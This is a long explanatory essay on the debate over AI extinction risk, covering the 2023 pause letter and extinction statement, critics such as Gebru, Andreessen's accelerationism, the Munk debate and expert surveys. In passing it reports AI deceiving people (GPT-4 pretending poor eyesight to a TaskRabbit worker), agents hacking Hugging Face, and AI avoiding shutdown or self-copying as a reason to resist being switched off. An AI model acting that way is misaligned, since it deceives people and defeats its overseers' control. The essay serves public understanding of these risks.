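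Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes individuals less attentive to AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content. Depending on the study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

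If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower. The table gives the effect of these headlines in points. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that extreme if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
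| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | **−0.42** | 0.051 |
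| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five, and mostly left views of immediate harms unchanged. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold. It did not recur in the third study, where the unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A plain average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points out of ten, so any distraction was small.

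However, a participant can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. A review published in September, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

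Extinction warnings may also not hold the public's attention well enough to distract from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in governing AI, concluded that these warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation. People became more concerned when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Money and law

The evidence about institutions is thinner. A critic would have to show that money or legislative time went to catastrophic risk and would otherwise have gone to present harms. Public grant records don't show this so far. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023, months after the extinction warnings made headlines. But foundations decide slowly, and nobody knows what they would have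 given without the warnings.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. The critics' best example is Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which did emphasise existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show what governments would have discussed instead.

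They also concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing racist and sexist text from training data would help people now but might not reduce the risk of extinction, so a regulator with one small team would have to choose between the two problems.

### Do the warnings flatter the companies?

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that OpenAI's talk of "massive risks" and Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down leads to deaths both make building the technology sound like a moral duty. To show that warnings serve the companies, a critic would need evidence that the warnings raise investment or weaken regulation. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines made AI seem more powerful, which loosely fits this idea, but the headlines would have the same effect if the warnings were sincere and correct.

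Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment than talk of catastrophe, and that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the dangers of their products. Advertising a danger also invites regulation. Companies can use the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculation about the future crowd out current problems. A company can emphasize either distant catastrophe or today's products to avoid rules on the other.

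### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres published their account of the ideology in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They had coined its acronym, TESCREAL, while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the news site that later hosted Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. It stands for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism: using technology to enhance human beings.
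- Extropianism and Cosmism: settling space and creating "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism: expecting superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better.
- Effective Altruism: using evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: treating effects on the far future as one of the most important considerations in ethics.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to breed better humans, developed transhumanism, and that all the other movements have close ties to it. Gebru and Torres see the eugenicists' prejudices in the community's preoccupation with IQ and in support for Charles Murray, a writer known for scientific racism. They say its members expect either paradise or doom from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that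 could do almost any intellectual task, and that rich sympathisers have put tens of billions of dollars into the cause. They accept that not everyone building AGI holds these views. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the critique, arguing that the promised utopia is supposed to liberate all of humanity but leaves out Black and marginalised people.

Overlaps of people and money are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that the eugenicists' prejudices passed into the software. This is because a model trained on the internet will pick up racist associations no matter who builds it, as Bender and colleagues had explained in 2021.

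Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label picks out real shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and Andreessen thinks delay kills people, yet both expect AI to transform the future. But Brennan objects that Torres assumes anyone who accepts one of the ideas accepts them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, and a longtermist who thought AI less dangerous than that would worry about the climate instead.

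Torres also disagrees with critics who think catastrophe is a fantasy. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, a position close to Yudkowsky's.

The paper's best argument does not depend on the history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres write that engineers can properly test a system only if it is built for a defined purpose. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree, and would count this as a reason for their fear.

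### The critics in 2026

Gebru has not changed her mind as AI systems have become more capable. In October, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she gave Democracy Now! an interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture. In November she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that AI data centres, which take a heavy environmental toll, aren't really necessary. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that stories of doom and of salvation both distract people from data centres and AI in war while executives get rich.

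Calling the systems faulty is no longer much of an argument against the danger. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were capable, and a capable but unreliable system is more dangerous than a weak one. Gebru's point about liability still holds, because it makes sense to hold builders responsible however capable their products are.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, makes a version of the distraction argument specific enough to check. In 2024 she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that officials had focused on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected how armed forces already use commercial models for surveillance and targeting. Mitchell has moved closer to the people she criticised in 2023. In February 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that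 nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people increase as they give up more control.

The two groups have sometimes wanted the same law. In April 2023, weeks after the row over the pause letter, AI Now published a brief, signed by Gebru and others, urging the European Union not to exempt general-purpose models from its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute was lobbying for this too. The final Act requires developers of such models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, much as Gebru and colleagues had asked. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

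## 2023: the warnings reach the public and opponents organise

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter published two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its best model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products or to stop AI research in general.

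The open letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for a system's power. It also guessed that the labs would privately like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to pause alone.

Fortune reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had helped create a popular open image generator. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text, also signed. The total later passed 31,000. Some early names were fake because the letter leaked before the institute had a working system for checking them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Yann LeCun refused because he disagreed with the premise, and Eliezer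 Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little.

No leading lab announced a pause in response. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he made no commitment. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date, and it released a chatbot in November.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, confirmed that he had left Google. Fortune reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. He didn't see how anyone could stop "bad actors". According to CNN, he said he had left to speak freely, not to criticise Google, which he called a "proper steward" of the technology. He didn't call for any particular law, so his departure mattered mainly as testimony. LeCun, an old friend, thought Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany", because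 Hinton used to expect human-level AI in 50 to 100 years and now expected it in perhaps 20.

### Altman's licences and the extinction statement

Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", according to PBS (2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific rules, Altman also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He wanted the United States to act first but thought that only a global approach would be effective, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. A week later OpenAI suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said that projects below a high capability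 threshold should not need licences.

Extinction barely came up at the hearing. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows Senator Richard Blumenthal reading Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not say how.

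Altman had also told the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he compared current models to a phone's auto-complete on a much larger scale. Two weeks later he signed a statement about extinction. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns GPT-4 and the second its successors, but some listeners understandably thought he was trying to have it both ways. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, wanted to build on existing regulators and regulate particular uses of AI. Others objected that licences would shield OpenAI from smaller competitors.

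The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed. So did executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta, LeCun's employer. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, according to their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

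The one-sentence statement of May 2023 contained no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about the pause could all sign it. Its stated purpose was only to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously. It achieved that, and critics could no longer say that only outsiders worried about extinction. Many went on to ask why people who believed this were still building the technology.

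### Marc Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen replied within a week with "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June. In October he followed it with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of an enemy campaign against progress. He wanted companies and open-source projects to build AI as fast as they could. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in AI start-ups.

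Andreessen argued that AI has no motives of its own, and called the idea that it would decide to kill people a "category error". He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". LeCun and Zador had made a similar argument in 2019, and the coffee robot is still the answer to it. A robot that plans how to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee, while a toaster doesn't plan and so has no reason to protect itself. Bengio gave a version of this answer to The Hub in June.

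Andreessen's point about motives also addresses only the first of three routes to disaster that the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described in the same series of interviews. In the first, an AI pursues a badly chosen goal. In the second, a person tells an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. In the third, which Tegmark thought people discussed too little, companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until humans are neither in control nor economically useful. Andreessen did address misuse separately, and thought that existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI would deal with it.

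Andreessen had a better case when he complained that people worried about AI had no testable hypothesis. The best-known evidence in 2023 was a test in which GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by pretending to have poor eyesight. The Future of Life Institute cited it in support of the letter. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found that a human had suggested using TaskRabbit, prompted GPT-4 at each step and typed everything in. The model had no access to the web. Her correction was fair, and it shows how little the models of the time could do alone. But the test was also an early example of what Andreessen said was missing. Altman's proposed check for self-copying is a testable hypothesis too, and GPT-4 passed an early version of it because it did not manage to replicate itself.

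Andrew Ng ran an informal test late in the year. He gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, told it that cutting carbon emissions was important and that humans caused most of them, and tried many prompts. GPT-4 never called the function and chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. This is decent evidence that a chatbot from 2023 would not take a crude goal literally. It is much weaker evidence about capable agents that work for days on tasks where breaking a rule helps, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

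Andreessen's manifesto says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Most of his opponents accept that delay would do some harm. Whether a pause would still be justified depends on numbers that Andreessen did not give. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AI will eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that a six-month pause delays this by a full six months. The pause would then lead to 3 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 3 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.04 percentage points.

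For someone who accepts Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, the pause would have to remove less than a hundredth of the risk. For the sceptic in the earlier table, at 0.16%, it would have to remove almost a quarter, which is a lot to expect of six months. The pause looks better if future generations are counted, and because the letter would have left most medical AI alone. Even if true, then, the premise may not settle anything between two people who disagree about the risk. A pause would remove none of the risk if nobody made progress on safety during it, and the letter's supporters never showed that six months was enough to achieve much.

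Tegmark compared AI with medicine, where companies must persuade a regulator that a drug is safe before they sell it. He thinks this is why people trust biotechnology and the industry thrives. The comparison also supports Andreessen's argument, since slow approval of good drugs does lead to deaths, though societies have mostly decided to accept them.

Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and use it for authoritarian control. This was his most persuasive premise, and some of his opponents shared it. Hinton said he hadn't signed the pause letter because the Chinese wouldn't stop if Americans did.

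The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building something uncontrollable. The first argument has looked doubtful since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model roughly level with one OpenAI had previewed four months before. The second is right if the danger is real, but it won't persuade a government that doubts the danger or expects its rival to ignore it.

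Still, the premise is an argument against a unilateral pause, and the letter had asked for one that included "all key actors". China was also taking steps on AI. In August 2023 it brought in rules that required security assessments for many public chatbots, largely to control political content, and in November, in Britain, it signed a declaration on AI risk. Andreessen's wish for open-source AI to spread freely is also in tension with his fear, because Chinese developers can download an open model as easily as anyone else.

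### Accelerationists and open-source advocates

The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Their movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", had started online in 2022 as a retort to effective altruism. Its founders argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are such systems, and that greater intelligence is the next step, so people should speed it up. Some adherents said they did not much mind whether the intelligence of the future was human. Even if the physics were right, the fact that something tends to happen is no reason to want it. In December *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer who was raising money for a company that designs AI chips.

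Garry Tan and others in Silicon Valley put "e/acc" next to their names. Few of them had studied the thermodynamics, and for most the label meant that they liked technology and disliked regulation. In November, Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered a compromise that he called "d/acc". He wanted to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be more careful with the rest.

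Open-source advocates had a narrower and better argument. In April Ng and LeCun had held a joint broadcast opposing the pause, in which they distinguished between regulating products and regulating research. In October Ng said that two bad ideas, that AI could cause extinction and that licences would make it safer, had combined into a terrible policy that would crush open-source developers. He and LeCun signed a statement that the software foundation Mozilla published on 31 October. Its signatories admitted that open models carry risks, but argued that closed ones do too, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Scrutiny has often made software safer when outsiders could find a flaw and everyone could install the fix, but it is less clear that this applies to AI models, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copies.

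### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). He defended his view in Toronto on 22 June at the Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), where he and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it.

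The two opponents gave different reasons for their position. Mitchell thought that superhuman AI was too far off to take seriously. According to infonews.ca's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*, she told the audience that it was a fallacy to think a machine could be smarter than humans in every respect and still lack a common-sense understanding of them. LeCun expected AI to surpass humans eventually, and said that making it safe was an engineering problem, like making jet engines safe. He argued that nobody could have made jet engines safe in 1930, before they existed, and that people would not build AI if it could not be made safe.

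In an exchange quoted in the post *Munk Debate on AI*, Bengio told LeCun, "It's interesting that you've been proposing solutions to the safety problem", since this meant that there was a problem to fix. Another exchange shows how little the motion divided the speakers. Tegmark said that his side was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", and LeCun called it "negligible".

Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, explains the confusion by comparing AI risk to fire. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outsider can say that they are no great threat, but the fire chief has to treat them as a very serious one because the chief's work keeps them from spreading. Byrnes says LeCun spoke like the outsider while proposing to do the fire chief's job. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thinks the real disagreement with LeCun is technical, because LeCun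 believes he knows roughly how to build an obedient human-level AI and Byrnes expects that design to fail. If it does, good people won't have an AI that obeys them, so LeCun's promise that they will have more powerful AI than bad people fails too. On Mitchell's fallacy, Byrnes replies that a machine could understand perfectly well what people value without caring about it, as some human psychopaths do.

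In his interview with The Hub before the debate, LeCun also predicted that language models of the ChatGPT type would disappear within five years, by June 2028, and be replaced by systems that are easier to control and can reason and plan. So far developers have trained language models to reason and plan rather than replacing them.

Before the debate 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64% to 36%, and since the organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, LeCun and Mitchell won. The voting system had broken down at the end, however, and people voted later by email, as von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, describes. (He first reported a final vote of 61% to 39%, before the organisers posted the official count.)

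Nobody has said how many people replied. If the two votes were separate random samples of 500 people, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 6 points, and it would take about 2,000 voters in each vote to distinguish a 3-point swing from chance. The voters had bought tickets to a debate about AI and then chosen to answer an email, so they were not random samples. At the start 92% said they might change their minds, but there was hardly any net movement. The clearest effect was on Bengio, who said at the end that he would probably redirect his research towards safety or harmless applications.

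### Bletchley and the new labels

Governments took up the warnings in the autumn. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. In October a British government paper on future risks concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from advanced AI, though it noted that many experts thought it very unlikely. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required companies to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception.

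British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control. It does not mention extinction, and it commits the signatories to little beyond co-operating on research and meeting again. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with Meta and other leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do such testing, and Bengio agreed to lead an international review of the science.

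This was modest compared with what people had asked for in the spring. Nobody paused, and no country created the licensing agency Altman had proposed. But officials now had staff and budgets to work on a danger that most of them had not discussed a year earlier, and this also gave opponents something to campaign against.

By then "doomer" had become an insult for anyone who wanted AI regulated on safety grounds, and accelerationists had coined "decel" for anyone who wanted to slow its development. On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Accelerationists celebrated his return, although he had signed the extinction statement in May. Many commentators described the episode as a victory for accelerationists over doomers, but the board had not mentioned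 a dispute about safety.

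## 2022 to 2026: what surveys and forecasting studies show about the disagreement

The extinction statement of May 2023 showed that many leading researchers took the danger seriously, but it did not show what the rest of the field thought. The best evidence on the wider field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. She ran the latest round in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences took part, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority.

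### What the surveys asked

Grace randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question and asks everyone a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording. The medians below come from the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part.

| What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
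| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affects the answers. In 2023 the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the version. The phrase Alexander quotes appears in all three versions, so "over half" in 2024 may not be an increase.

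The medians also don't represent a consensus among AI researchers, because their answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered the first version in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the 5% median because a minority gave very high figures.

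Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* why he had declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from a doomer's perspective, and that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. The second criticism fairly describes the last question in the table, but the other three don't ask respondents to make that assumption, and their medians are no lower than the last question's.

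Low response rates are a bigger worry. About 15% of the people Grace contacted in 2023 took part. Tens of thousands ignored the 2024 invitation, so that year's rate was probably below 10%. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that it paid respondents, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its best reply is that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Those people are unlikely to have taken the survey to make a point about extinction.

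Some bias surely remains, but only a large bias would change the overall finding. If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, a bare majority of respondents would correspond to about 34% of the field.

People also handle small probabilities badly. AI Impacts acknowledges a forecasting study in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that a person who really means one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The reply is reasonable, but the size of the effect is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

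AI Impacts also concedes that it doesn't know what respondents had in mind. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone survives, and some write-in answers explicitly described dangers other than extinction. Headlines such as "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore overstate the result.

### Other polls up to late 2026

Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from the ESPAI to survey people attending a Harvard event on existential risk. Their mean estimate before the event began was 50.5%.

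Polls that offer a choice of dangers find concern spread widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which collected the judgements of 272 experts over several rounds. The experts picked the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030, and no area was chosen by more than 27% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the centralisation of power and by disinformation. According to MIT Sloan, the experts still rated catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. Critics who focus on present harms and people who fear extinction can both find support in these results, since the leading concerns include concentrated power as well as mass violence.

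Two polls from autumn 2026 asked about trade-offs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the American national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe "at or above" the level they would tolerate to pursue global leadership in AI. That majority includes people who find the risk just about acceptable. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is similar to what the 2023 pause letter had asked for.

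Kauk put the first ESPAI question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, so a user who asks chatbots about the risk will find far more agreement than one who asks AI researchers. Loss of control was named as the likeliest cause in 88% of the answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published polls, as modified by the companies' alignment training. Their answers therefore shouldn't be counted as 241 more expert opinions.

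### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

None of these polls explains why people in the same field disagree so much. Severin Field investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought they could switch off a system that misbehaved, and tended to want AGI sooner. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation.

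The table shows how many respondents agreed with some of the statements, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
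| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. The two are compatible, since a risk can deserve attention from specialists even if its loudest advocates exaggerate it. The differences between professions appear large, but probably only seven safety researchers answered, since every average for that group is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship.

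Field's most quoted finding is about familiarity. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem. (The abstract says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit the 63% figure.) The people least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried, and Field concludes that better communication should start by explaining the concepts.

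The correlation between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI could easily arise because people who already fear AI read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary, while those who think it is nonsense don't bother. People can also understand the argument for instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since it can be explained in a few sentences with the example of a robot fetching coffee. LeCun knew the argument in 2019 and remained unconvinced. Testing whether ignorance causes scepticism would require sceptics to spend a long time on the arguments, and two studies had them do roughly that.

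### Two attempts to reach agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before ChatGPT came out. Of the 169 participants, some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over the next few months or years. They worked alone and then in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Because a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded, the institute rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting one another's forecasts.

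*The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were meant to produce a consensus, but the two groups did not converge. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

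The experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried, and the superforecasters may have known too little about AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried a smaller, more intensive project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided people in general are.

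The Forecasting Research Institute reports that after two months of reading and argument, the concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that differences in information could not explain the disagreement, because if they did, so much exposure to opposing views would have changed more minds. The sample is tiny, but this is better evidence than Field's correlation, and it suggests that explaining instrumental convergence would not persuade many well-informed sceptics.

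Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty.

Probability explains part of this. A person's estimate of catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of some event multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that event. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% says a certain test result would raise their estimate to the concerned group's 20%. To be consistent, they can give that result a chance of at most 0.12 divided by 20, which is 0.6%. So sceptics hardly expect to see any evidence that could convert them, and they have already taken into account the results they do expect.

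#### Timescales

The two groups largely agreed about capability. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how quickly. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

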